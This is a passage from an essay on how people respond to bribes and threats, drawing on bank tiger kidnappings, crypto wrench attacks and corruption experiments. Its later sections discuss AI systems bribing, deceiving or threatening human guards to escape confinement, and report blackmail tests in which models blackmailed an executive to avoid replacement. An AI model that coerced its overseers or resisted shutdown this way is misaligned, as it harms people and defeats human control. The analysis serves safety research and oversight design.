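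Many of the stolen notes also became very hard to spend, because Northern Bank printed its own banknotes and replaced them with new ones after the robbery.

### The Bank of Ireland robbery

In February 2009 a gang took hostages to coerce Shane Travers, a 24-year-old employee at Bank of Ireland's College Green branch in Dublin. He filled bags with cash while colleagues were in the building, drove to a railway station less than two miles away, and gave a gang member his car with the money inside. Bank Systems & Technology reported a loss of about €7 million.

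The Irish Examiner's *Heist similar to Northern Bank robbery* reports that bank staff were supposed to raise the alarm as soon as they were away from the kidnappers. Banks also had to alert the police before letting an employee leave with money for a gang. The Irish Times' *Banks pledge review of security* reports that Bank of Ireland rang the police at least ten minutes after Travers had left, by which time he would have been almost at the station. Dermot Ahern, the justice minister, said that an earlier call would have let the police prepare an operation. The bank's chief executive emailed staff his sympathy and reminded them to follow "tried and tested procedures".

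These fallback rules did not require Travers to refuse the gang to its face, only to tell someone while he appeared to obey. Even that was a lot to ask of a man whose family might die if the gang noticed. But the bank had the duty to call the police before the money left, and its managers were slow too, though most had no relatives in danger. In a later raid, more than two hours seem to have passed before Bank of Ireland officials told the police, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern ‘concerned’ over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*. Managers may have feared that their call would get a hostage killed, which would be harder to live with than losing the bank's money.

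People disagreed about whether the rules were realistic. The Irish Times reported that Senator Jerry Buttimer said nobody with a gun to their own head and their children's heads at 6.15 in the morning would follow protocols. But a police source told the newspaper that banks had followed the protocols in other recent attempts, leading to foiled raids and arrests (*Ahern seeks tiger robbery report*). Another senior source said that when one gang gets away with money, others tend to try the same.

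Both sides could be right, because the employee and the police weigh different things. Suppose an alarm raises the chance of a hostage dying by one percentage point, while a successful robbery encourages two more raids, each with a 2% chance of a death. Raising the alarm then saves lives on average, but the employee's family bears all the extra risk while strangers benefit.

Some employees do raise the alarm. In 1992 a man took Alan Butts, a Los Angeles bank manager, hostage along with his wife and three children. He strapped what looked like explosives to Butts and his wife, then sent Butts to fetch cash. Butts called the police from his branch, though he had no way of knowing that the explosives were fake. The man fled and the family was unharmed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

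There are too few figures to say how common this is. The Irish justice minister told the Oireachtas (2010), Ireland's parliament, that police had recorded 13 tiger kidnappings from 2005 to 2009, six of them in 2009, and another five in 2010 by mid-November. These counts don't separate employees who raised the alarm from those who stayed silent, and the police kept the sums taken and the protocols secret. The best-known cases are those in which a gang escaped with a fortune, so they probably make silence look more common than it was.

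The banks eventually agreed to limit how much cash an employee could reach. The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed* reports that the limit was meant to ensure staff followed the protocol, and that people hoped it would help staff act dispassionately. By agreeing to it, the banks tacitly admitted that the instructions alone had asked too much of staff.

### Violent attacks on cryptocurrency holders

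Anyone who has the secret code for a cryptocurrency wallet, called its private key, can send the wallet's contents to anybody, and usually no bank can reverse the payment. People in the industry call a violent attempt to get into a wallet a "wrench attack", after a webcomic about getting past encryption by threatening the owner of the data with a $5 wrench.

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 105 attacks that the press reported between 2014 and October 2023. Attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unknown. Jameson Lopp, who runs a security company and keeps a public list of attacks, gave a similar success rate in his talk *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* (2025). The two figures aren't independent, because nearly all of the press reports came from Lopp's list. *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto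 attacks in 2026* (The Block, 2026) gives more recent figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis.

| Data | Period | Attacks | Attackers succeeded or got paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordekian and colleagues | 2014 to October 2023 | 105 | 67% |
| Lopp | Up to mid-2025 | About 225 | 66% |
| Chainalysis | 2024 | Not stated | 67% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Not stated | 49% |
| Chainalysis | January to late June 2026 | Not stated | 26% |

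In the first row, 29% of the 99 attacks with a known outcome failed, but those failures were not necessarily refusals. An attack also counts as a failure if the wallet was empty, the victim gave a false key, or the police arrived in time. Some of the successes involved no decision by the victim, since a few attackers drugged people and others grabbed a phone. BitPinas' *2025 Sees Surge in Wrench Attacks as Weekly Average Hits One* (2025) reports Lopp's view that failures usually come from general security habits rather than anything specific to cryptocurrency.

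Many attacks also go unrecorded. Ordekian and colleagues heard about 11 attacks in interviews, and victims had reported only two of them to the police. Every victim they interviewed had signed up as an expert and disclosed the attack only during the conversation. It is hard to say whether underreporting makes the success rate look too high or too low, because people who paid may be ashamed, and people who lost nothing may see no point in drawing attention to their wealth.

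The number of attacks is rising. CertiK, a blockchain security company, verified 72 in 2025, 75% more than in 2024 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). It verified 52 in the first half of 2026, 33 of them in France (*Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks*, 2026). France's interior minister put the French total for the same period at 77. Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause is a tax official who allegedly sold files on wealthy holders, including their addresses and holdings.

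Between 2024 and mid-2026, the share of attempts that ended in payment fell from 67% to 26%. Chainalysis attributes this to a wave of less carefully targeted attacks in France, so the fall doesn't mean that victims have become braver. Suppose attackers who have researched their victim get paid 67% of the time, and those who have picked a name from an old list get paid 15% of the time. If four-fifths of attacks are of the second kind, the overall share is about 25%, even though people facing each kind of attack behave as before.

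The sums of money support this explanation. Attackers sought about $180 million in 2025, counting failed demands and blocked transfers, and took $58 million, or 32%. In the first half of 2026 they sought $107 million and took just over $30 million, or 28%. The share of money taken fell much less than the share of attempts that succeeded, as we would expect if many of the additional failures involved people with little to take.

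Several victims in 2026 gave up large sums. In March, attackers forced a couple in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. In April, armed intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and got roughly $820,000. In Britain, a victim known as Sillytuna handed over about $24 million under physical force.

Other cases are harder to classify. French commandos rescued David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, after two days in captivity in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. A rescued victim might have given way if held longer. In Malaysia, kidnappers held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026 and demanded ten million USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. His family reportedly gave way and paid three million, but the authorities froze and recovered 2.46 million, which left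 the kidnappers with about 5% of what they had demanded.

At least one victim seems to have refused under extreme pressure. According to Lopp, attackers in New York tortured a man for two or three weeks in 2025, and he escaped without giving them anything.

Attackers increasingly target cryptocurrency holders' relatives and acquaintances. Chainalysis found that they did so in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021, and in over 40% of cases in France. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) reports that police arrested five people for allegedly dousing an influencer's father in petrol. CertiK believes most holders will abandon their security procedures once a loved one is in immediate danger. It gives no refusal rate to support this, but the shift towards relatives suggests that attackers agree, or that they find relatives easier to catch.

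### Coinbase and the bribed support staff

In 2025 criminals bribed outside support staff for Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' personal data. They then demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase publicly refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals.

The support workers broke their employer's trust for money, though nobody was holding their families hostage. It is unclear how many others turned down the bribe, but the criminals didn't need many to accept. If 3% of workers would take such a bribe, approaching 100 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97^100), as long as nobody reports the approach first.

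Refusing was easier for Coinbase than for Travers. Its executives had time to take advice, and no one was holding their loved ones at gunpoint. Coinbase also had little reason to think that paying would end the threat, because a blackmailer can promise to delete stolen data and still keep a copy. The Iraqi prisoners who expected more torture whatever they said had similarly little reason to give way.

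Customers were still exposed after Coinbase refused. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a warning that criminals could use the data to identify customers and track them down. When a company refuses blackmail over customer records, part of the risk falls on its customers, although paying would not have made them safe either. Coinbase's refusal also did not end extortion attempts in the industry. According to CertiK, the exchange Kraken later disclosed one, after insiders in its customer support had recorded screens showing client data.

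The bribes bought data because the support workers had access to it. The workers had no power to empty customers' accounts, so no bribe or threat could make them do it. A tighter limit on how many records each worker could open would have protected more of the data.

### How locks and shared approval work

Banks have used the same idea since the nineteenth century, when they began fitting time locks to their vaults. The inventors of these locks wanted to stop criminals from kidnapping and torturing the people who knew the combination. In May 1875, a few days after a bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, installed a time lock, a gang took a banker's family hostage and ordered him to open the vault. The gang left with nothing and did not harm the family. Because the banker could not open the vault, he didn't have to choose between his family and the bank's money, and the outcome did not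 depend on his courage.

A delay on cryptocurrency withdrawals works similarly. In two of the attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the victim gave in and started a transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours and the victim cancelled it in time. Both attackers failed to get all the money. A delay can therefore lower an attacker's chance of success without making anyone more willing to refuse.

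Delays also force attackers to hold people for longer. If a gang has a 2% chance of being discovered each hour, its chance of avoiding discovery is 98% for a one-hour robbery, 62% for 24 hours, and 23% for three days.

A multisignature wallet splits control of the money by requiring a certain number of keys from a larger set, such as two out of three, for any payment. An attacker who captures one keyholder can't move the money, and the owners can still reach it if they lose one key. Ordekian and colleagues warn that such wallets are harder to set up and that users may lock themselves out. Requiring more keys makes theft harder but also raises the risk that the owners lose access by accident.

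Limits reduce how much an attacker can gain from one successful threat or bribe. A cryptocurrency holder can keep a small wallet for spending and protect the rest with delays and shared keys. Belfast Media reported that a gang in Belfast held a bank worker's father and sister hostage but got only the cashiers' floats. If those floats were all that the employee could reach, the limit saved most of the bank's money. It did not protect his family, because the gang discovered how little there was only after taking them hostage. Limits can also interfere with ordinary business. Northern Bank's vault held so much in December 2004 partly because customers needed cash for Christmas.

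None of these devices helps much if one person can switch them off. If a manager can cancel a 24-hour delay with one password, a kidnapper has as much reason to target that manager as one who can open the vault. CertiK advises institutions to list everyone who can move funds, approve transactions or reset access.

### If attackers don't know or don't believe it

For a lock to protect people as well as money, attackers must know about it and believe it works. The gang in Great Barrington had probably not heard about the device, which was only days old, and gained nothing by taking a family hostage. Other gangs might have hurt the family out of anger or to test whether the banker was lying. Attackers may be unable to tell a victim who truthfully says "I can't" from one who is refusing.

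Suppose a gang believes a man has $5 million and thinks there is a 10% chance he is lying about his lock. Continuing to hurt him is then worth $500,000 to the gang on average, less the risk of getting caught. He has to convince them almost completely before they have a reason to stop.

Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could produce a false proof that a wallet is empty. This decoy might satisfy an attacker who has never heard of the feature, but once attackers learn that such proofs exist, they have less reason to believe anyone who shows them an empty wallet, including people whose wallets really are empty. An attacker can, however, check a time lock himself by entering the right combination and seeing that the door stays shut. He can also see that a wallet requires a second signature from someone in another country.

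It would be better if the attacker knew about the lock before he came. Schelling's trucks carried signs for this reason, and a bank can put a similar notice on its door. Private holders have a harder choice, because advertising the lock also reveals that they have bitcoin. Lopp advises holders to keep quiet about their wealth, as do most of the people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed. That seems right for someone whom criminals haven't noticed. A well-known founder can no longer rely on secrecy and has more to gain from advertising the lock.

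Attackers who believe that approval is shared may seize several people at once, as the Northern Bank gang did. This is a weakness of shared approval, but each extra person requires more guards and makes the attack more likely to fail. If a gang needs four guards for each household, five keyholders would require 20 guards. If it has an 80% chance of seizing each household without anyone noticing, its chance of success falls from 64% with two households to 33% with five.

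Requiring several keyholders to approve a transfer only works if they are hard to find and live apart. A couple who each hold one of the two keys to a wallet get almost no protection from a home invasion, because the attackers find both of them in the same house. Having more keyholders than a transfer requires can also help attackers. If any two of five people can approve a transfer, a gang can choose the two who are easiest to reach or who have small children. An organisation can reduce this problem by announcing that it requires several approvals while keeping the approvers' names secret.

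A delay has a similar weakness. The victims who cancelled their transfers could do so because they contacted the exchange within 24 hours. A gang that knows about the delay can hold its hostage until it ends, which prolongs the ordeal. The Malaysian kidnappers held their victim for four days, so a one-day delay might not have hindered them. A longer delay would discourage more gangs but could be worse for anyone kidnapped by a gang willing to wait.

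It therefore helps if someone other than the person under threat can cancel a transfer. CertiK recommends emergency freezes that don't depend on that person alone. If a transfer has to wait for a day and any of three people in different cities can stop it, a gang would have to seize or deceive all three for the whole day. But whoever stops the transfer might risk a colleague's life, and the managers in Dublin hesitated over a telephone call. An automatic freeze on any unusual transfer, which nobody could lift until everyone involved had appeared in person, would spare them that decision too.

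## Experiments that raise the stakes

Experimenters can offer different sums to similar people at random, whereas Montesinos fitted each bribe to the person. The experimental sums are mostly small, but random assignment makes it much easier to isolate the effect of the amount offered.

### Bribes hidden in exam papers

*Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* (Armantier and Boly, 2008) describes an experiment disguised as a part-time job marking exam papers, which a recruiting firm advertised in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in July 2007. Each grader sat alone in a room with 20 papers. The eleventh contained a banknote and a message: "Please, find few mistakes in my exam paper". That paper had 20 mistakes, and a candidate with more than 15 failed. Staff looked in every 15 minutes, so a grader could refuse the bribe by reporting it. The graders learned about the experiment only after all the sessions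 were over.

The job paid 5,000 CFA francs, about a sixth of the monthly minimum wage. The bribe was usually 1,000 francs, but it was 2,000 for one group. Armantier and Boly also ran the experiment in a laboratory in Montreal, where the bribe was about C$4 or C$8 and the graders knew that researchers were studying them. Each group in the table had between 30 and 45 people.

| Group | Refused in Ouagadougou | Refused in Montreal |
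|---|---|---|
| Usual wage and bribe | 52% | 33% |
| Double bribe | 31% | 34% |
| 40% higher wage | 63% | 52% |
| Fines for inaccurate grading | 59% | 34% |

Doubling the bribe lowered the refusal rate by 21 percentage points in Ouagadougou and made no difference in Montreal. The groups were small, so the true fall in Ouagadougou could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points. But *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field* (Armantier and Boly, 2013) added a laboratory in Burkina Faso, where the effect appeared again. *On the External Validity of Corruption Lab Experiments* (Boly, 2012) reports that people in Ouagadougou took bribes about as often in the laboratory as in the field, so knowing that researchers were watching seems to have mattered little there.

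In the bribe-and-punishment model, an official who faces no threat accepts any bribe that is at least *c*, the cost to her of taking it. Doubling the bribe therefore changes the answer only for people whose *c* lies between the two amounts. About a fifth of the graders in Ouagadougou seem to have had a *c* between 1,000 and 2,000 francs, while hardly anyone in Montreal had one between C$4 and C$8. A third of the Montreal graders refused C$8, and these results don't show how many of them would have taken C$800.

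The effect of the higher wage fits this model less well. The wage cancels out of the model, so a raise should not change refusals, yet it seems to have increased them in both cities. Perhaps generous pay made graders feel that they owed their employer honest work.

Many graders also took the bribe but failed the paper anyway. In Ouagadougou, half of those who accepted the smaller bribe did this, as did 35% of those who accepted the larger one. When the bribe doubled, the share of all graders who took it and passed the paper rose from 24% to 45%. Some of these passes were probably due to careless marking, because 26% of the graders who refused the smaller bribe also passed the paper.

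None of the graders in Ouagadougou were professionals, and most of those in Montreal were students. Boly describes an experiment in Indonesia in which public servants were less willing than students to take part in corruption. Experienced guards may therefore refuse more often than these graders did, although the bribes people offer them can be far larger.

### Unfair offers in Indian villages

Economists have tested much larger sums with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a pot of money with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. When the proposer offers 20 rupees out of 100, a responder who rejects gives up 20 rupees to stop him from getting 80. She has made no promise to refuse, but she accepts a loss so that an unfair demand fails, as a government does when it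 turns down a hostage-taker.

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in villages in India with pots from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about a year's income. The researchers nudged proposers towards low offers because otherwise there might have been too few unfair offers to test.

As the pot grew, responders rejected offers less often, even though proposers offered a smaller percentage of it. The amount offered in rupees still rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the pot was worth about a month's income. When it was worth a year's income, they rejected one of 24 offers (4%). With so few offers, the underlying rate could be as high as about 20%.

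A responder can lose only the share she is offered, so even the people who refused at the second-highest level gave up less than it might seem. Rejecting 15% of a month's income would cost a responder about four and a half days' income, while rejecting 15% of a year's income would cost her about eight weeks' income. Many villagers could afford to lose a few days' income to punish an unfair proposer, but very few were willing to lose two months' income.

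Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, looked at sums from roughly $1 to $10,000 and found that responders would accept a smaller share as the pot grew. But they concluded that buying away people's concern for fairness completely would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible.

### Lost wallets

People can also be more honest when the temptation is larger. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee at the counter to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases that held a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address, and nearly all also held a key. Some contained no money and others contained $13.45,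 adjusted for local prices.

Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. The reporting rate in those countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

The researchers got back over 98% of the money in the wallets they collected, so the employees who wrote to the owners were not keeping the cash. Security cameras and witnesses made little difference, so fear of getting caught doesn't explain the pattern well. Employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key. Because the key was useful only to the owner, this difference suggests that employees cared about the owner's loss. In surveys, people also said that failing to return a wallet would feel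 more like stealing if it held more money.

Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with resisting temptation. An employee who ignores a wallet without money gains almost nothing and may not want to bother emailing the owner. The rise between $13.45 and $94.15 is harder to explain this way, but a busy person might still make more effort to return the larger sum.

The wallet results may differ from those of the other experiments because keeping more money does more harm to the owner, so *c* rises along with the temptation. Passing a bad exam paper is the same wrong whether the bribe is 1,000 francs or 2,000. Someone who guards a vault or a secret is usually in the graders' position, because a briber can double his offer without asking for anything more. But a guard might take a very large offer as a sign that the favour would do more harm than he had thought, and refuse for that reason.

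### Whether people lie more for larger rewards

Lying experiments give mixed evidence on this explanation. In a common version, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and gets a dollar for each point. The average report should be about 3.5 if everyone is honest, and it will be 6 if everyone lies as much as possible. A group that averages 4.2 has taken 28% of what it could have gained by lying (0.7 out of 2.5).

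*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the top reward from a few cents to about $50 hardly changed how much they lied.

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments that used die rolls, coin flips, number puzzles that participants marked themselves, or sender–receiver games, in which one player can profit by giving another false advice. Larger rewards led to more lying in the sender–receiver games but not in the tasks without a second player. This counts against the explanation based on harm, because in a typical sender–receiver game the liar gains what the other player loses, so a larger reward also makes the lie more harmful.

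People may also hold back because they worry that reporting a six for $50 will make them look like liars to the experimenter. The economists Kajackaite and Gneezy removed this worry by asking participants to think of a number before rolling a die, then report whether the roll matched. Nobody could prove that a participant had lied, and larger rewards led to more lying. Raising a bribe may therefore work best when the briber can also convince the target that no one will find out.

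The research on lying has serious weaknesses. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, even studies that all use coin flips differ too much to combine. Since 2021, journals have also retracted several well-known studies of dishonesty because of doubts about their data. The wallet experiment is more informative about temptation in ordinary life, since the employees didn't know anyone was studying them.

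### Whether people can predict what they will do

Someone who promises to refuse is partly predicting their own conduct. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict how often Americans would report the wallets. The actual rates in the table combine the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, so they show only roughly how wrong the predictions were.

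| Money in the wallet | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction | Actually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

Sixty-four per cent of the public and 49% of the economists expected reporting to fall as the money increased. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly expected it to rise. Both groups overestimated how self-interested strangers would be.

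People seem to make the opposite mistake about themselves. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave participants £20, with £1 for each of 20 rounds. In each round, participants could give up some of the pound to make an electric shock to another person milder, or keep the money and watch the shock on video. The other person was working with the researchers and the videos were prerecorded, but participants believed the pain was real.

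Most people who only imagined this choice said they would keep none of the money, but nearly everyone who actually faced it kept some, and on average they kept more than half. If asked beforehand, most of them would probably have sincerely promised never to hurt a stranger for money.

The second part of the study is more encouraging, because people's answers came closer to what others had really done when the imaginary situation was described in more detail, including what the participant stood to gain. An employer might therefore learn more by asking guards to imagine a particular demand, with the sum and the consequences spelled out, than by asking them to endorse a rule. If a guard admits that he might give in, the employer can add a safeguard at that point.

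People find pain harder to imagine than money. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011), in *What Constitutes Torture?*, asked people to judge interrogation methods while some of them felt a mild form of the suffering those methods cause. People with an arm in ice water judged exposure to cold more painful and less acceptable than comfortable people did. Tired people judged sleep deprivation more harshly. Ten minutes after taking their arm out of the ice water, people judged much like those who had never put it in.

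These participants were judging how bad a method was, not predicting whether they would give in to it. But someone who underestimates a pain is also likely to underestimate how much he would do to stop it. The ten-minute result also suggests that trainees in mock prisons may learn useful techniques but, a week later, be almost as overconfident about pain as they were before.

### Money for a sacred value

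Some people treat a value as sacred, meaning they won't trade it for any amount of money or comfort. Most of the Jehovah's Witnesses in the Nazi camps seem to have treated their faith this way. If a guard felt the same about his duty, a larger bribe would not make him more likely to accept and might insult him.

*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants reacted to imaginary peace deals that required their own side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some read only the basic deal. Others read it with an added material benefit, such as money for their people. In a third version, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

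Participants who did not treat the issue as sacred opposed the deal less strongly when it came with a material benefit. The added benefit made those who did treat it as sacred angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. But their opposition softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession, even though the concession brought them no material benefit.

A similar pattern appeared in Iran. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*, found that a minority of Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred, and that offering them material benefits for giving it up made them more hostile to a deal. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

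Both studies measured how people felt about imaginary deals, and the participants could not have accepted or rejected a real one. The deals were also offers to a whole people, and a man furious at the idea of selling his nation's land might still take a secret private payment. Most of the people who grew angrier already opposed the deal, so the studies are stronger evidence that refusals became firmer than that more people refused.

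A sacred value may protect a guard from bribes much better than from threats. An offer of money for a sacred duty insults him, and he can refuse it without feeling any conflict. But if someone threatens to kill his daughter, he has to choose between two things he would never sell. The settlers softened when the other side gave up something sacred, which suggests that people will consider trading one sacred thing for another. A guard might therefore give up his duty to save his child without feeling that he had sold it.

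### From a year's income to a threat of death

The largest real prize in these experiments was a year's income in an Indian village, and the largest bribe was about two days' minimum wage in Burkina Faso. A bribe of 40 years' minimum wage there would be about 7,200 times as large and would let someone stop working for life. The results from Ouagadougou are a poor guide to how many people would refuse such a bribe.

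Armantier and Boly found that 52% of graders refused the bribe and 31% refused when it was doubled, but these two rates can't show whether some graders would refuse any sum. If every doubling cut the odds of refusal by the same proportion as the first one did, only about one grader in 6,000 would refuse after ten doublings, when the bribe would be about a million francs, or nearly three years' minimum wage. If instead a quarter of the graders would refuse any sum and the rest would accept a large enough bribe, the refusal rate would level off at 25%. Both assumptions fit the observed rates, and testing them would require much larger bribes.

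Larger bribes would be expensive and would raise ethical problems. A question in the summary of the Indian experiment is whether researchers should offer poor villagers the chance of a year's income and then nudge proposers towards offers that are more likely to leave both players with nothing. At the highest stakes, one pair got nothing.

No ethics committee would let researchers threaten participants with death or lead them to believe that their children had been kidnapped. Participants with an arm in ice water could take it out at any time, and the graders, villagers and hotel clerks could all refuse the money and be no worse off than before. In the bribe-and-punishment model, the experiments vary *b*, the size of the bribe, while *p*, the punishment for refusing, stays at or near zero, so they can't show how often people refuse under threat of death. The records of prisoners, judges and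 kidnapped families, though flawed, are still better evidence of that.

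## People guarding AI systems

The people in these records and experiments faced other people, but an overseer may also face the AI system itself, which can talk to him, learn what he cares about and make him an offer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would be unsafe to cut a very capable system off from the world except for conversations with a human gatekeeper, because people are too easy to persuade or trick. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine a similar arrangement in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and conclude that even an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, presents considerable challenges.

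Applied to bribes and threats, the worry rests on five premises:

1. Most people give way at some level of stakes.
2. A more capable AI system can offer or threaten more.
3. It can make its offers and threats believable.
4. One person giving way is enough.
5. The system can keep trying.

If an AI system needs only one guard to give in and can approach hundreds, a few weak guards are enough for it to succeed, even if most would refuse.

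### Whether most people give way at some level

Most of the American prisoners in Hanoi eventually made a statement, and Indian villagers almost stopped rejecting unfair offers once a year's income was at stake. But 19 of the 31 Iraqi opponents of Saddam Hussein said they had given no accurate information under torture, and Judge Sánchez charged Escobar after gunmen had killed another judge who had charged him. Nobody has offered $40 million to a representative group of guards, so the share who would refuse it could be close to zero or quite large.

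Guards of AI systems may also have an unusual reason to refuse. If a father guarding a system thinks its release could kill everyone, refusing also protects his daughter. But this reason is strong only if he thinks release is very dangerous. Suppose he believes there is a 50% chance that kidnappers will kill her if he refuses, and a 10% chance that release will kill everyone. If he cares only about her, he will release the system. He would have even less reason to refuse if the system persuaded him that release was harmless.

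### Whether a confined system can deliver

A confined AI system has no bank account and can't send anyone to the guard's house. It can promise him $40 million after its release, but by then it will no longer need him and will have less reason to pay. Montesinos, by contrast, had to keep paying Peru's judges because he wanted their help again the next month. If the guard thinks there is a 1% chance the system will pay, the offer is worth $400,000 to him on average, before he considers the risk of prison or what else the system might do once it is free.

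The system could get around this by giving a guard valuable information before asking for anything. It might tell him which shares to buy, or solve a problem for him that greatly advances his career. He can check that the help works before he does anything in return, but by then he is partway through the kind of gradual recruitment that Kuo used on Bergersen. Having a second person read everything the system writes would make it much harder for the system to bribe a guard privately.

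A confined system can punish a guard for refusing to release it only if it gets out some other way. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 2% chance that a colleague will release the system, and a 10% chance that it would then punish people who had refused. He would put his risk of punishment at 0.2%. If he became convinced that somebody would release it, his estimate would rise to 10%. Guards are therefore easier to threaten if they believe that guards always give in eventually, whether or not that is true.

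These objections apply much less to the systems companies use today, because many of these systems can send email and some can spend money. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model found the information it used as leverage in company email. A company could reduce the risk of blackmail by keeping its overseers' messages away from the systems they oversee.

People outside the company can also carry out physical threats that an AI system can't carry out itself. A criminal gang that wants access to a powerful model can hold a hostage, and an AI system can help the gang choose one. In a simulation described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

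### Offers that don't look like bribes

An honest guard would recognise a suitcase of cash as a bribe, but he might not recognise an AI system's offer to help treat his son's fatal disease as one. The system could tell him that it has found a promising treatment but needs a connection to an outside laboratory to finish the work. Curing diseases may be what the company built the system for, so the guard could grant the connection and feel that he is doing his job.

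In the bribe-and-punishment model, this offer combines an enormous bribe with a very low *c*, which is what the guard loses by doing the favour. He doesn't have to think of himself as corrupt, and most of his friends would sympathise. A sacred value may not keep him from accepting either, because his son's life is also sacred to him.

It is also unclear whether this is an offer or a threat, although in either case the guard's son dies if the guard refuses. If the guard expected no help from the system, it is an offer, because refusing leaves him where he was. But if the system already has the treatment and its job is to share what it knows, withholding the treatment until he grants access is a threat. Nozick's example of a slave owner who proposes to skip a beating in return for a service raises the same question about which baseline to use.

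A useful check is whether the system could hand over its result without getting anything in return. A finished treatment is information, so the system could write it down for doctors to test. A system that refuses to do this is bargaining. A system that really needs a laboratory is harder to deal with, because refusing it could lead to many deaths besides the boy's.

Someone else should decide whether to grant the connection when the request involves the guard's son. Judges step aside from cases that involve their families, and a guard could do the same. His colleagues might still grant the connection, but they would weigh one boy against the danger, as a minister weighs one hostage. This rule fails if the guard says nothing about his son, so he needs to be able to step aside without harming his career.

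### The threat to torture copies of the guard

*The AI in a Box Boxes You*, a 2010 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, describes a threat that an AI system might carry out while still confined to its computer. After a guard refuses to release it, the system tells him that unless he changes his mind, it will create several million conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will have experienced the same last few minutes as the guard, and will be tortured only if it refuses to release the system. The system then asks the guard how certain he is that he is outside the box.

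If there are five million copies and the guard cannot tell whether he is one of them, the chance that he is the original is about one in five million. A guard who accepted this argument would have a selfish reason to give in.

The guard has good reasons to doubt the system's threat to torture copies of him. To copy him exactly, the system would need to know an enormous amount about his brain, which it can't learn from a text conversation. It would also need the computing power to run millions of minds, while the guard's colleagues control the hardware and can switch it off. Once he has refused, torturing the copies gains the system nothing unless it expects to threaten somebody else who will hear about it.

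If the guard is a copy, pressing his release button can't free the system, because the button isn't connected to anything. Pressing it can only save him from torture, and only if the system keeps its word. The threat can free the system only because the original guard, reasoning just like the copies, would press a real button. If the system knows that he always refuses, it has no reason to make the threat.

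A guard might still worry about a small chance that the threat is real. If that chance is one in a million, a guard who cares only about himself faces an average of 8.8 hours of torture (a thousand years divided by a million), which he might accept to prevent a disaster. For a guard who cares equally about all five million copies, the average is 5,000 years in total. The threat is therefore stronger against conscientious people, whom an employer would normally want for the job.

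The system can type a larger number as easily as a smaller one. If five million copies don't move the guard, it can say five trillion. Anyone who judged such threats by their size would have to obey whoever claimed the largest number. It seems more sensible to believe a threat less as it grows, and to decide before the conversation starts that a guard who hears one will end the session and report it without having to solve the puzzle first.

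### Blackmail tests

Anthropic ran each of 16 models 100 times in each version of its blackmail scenario. In one version, the company had told the model to promote American interests but then changed direction, and was about to replace it with a model that shared the new direction. In the other, the model faced replacement but had no such conflict with the company. The table shows how often eight of the models blackmailed the executive.

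| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not come close to eliminating it.

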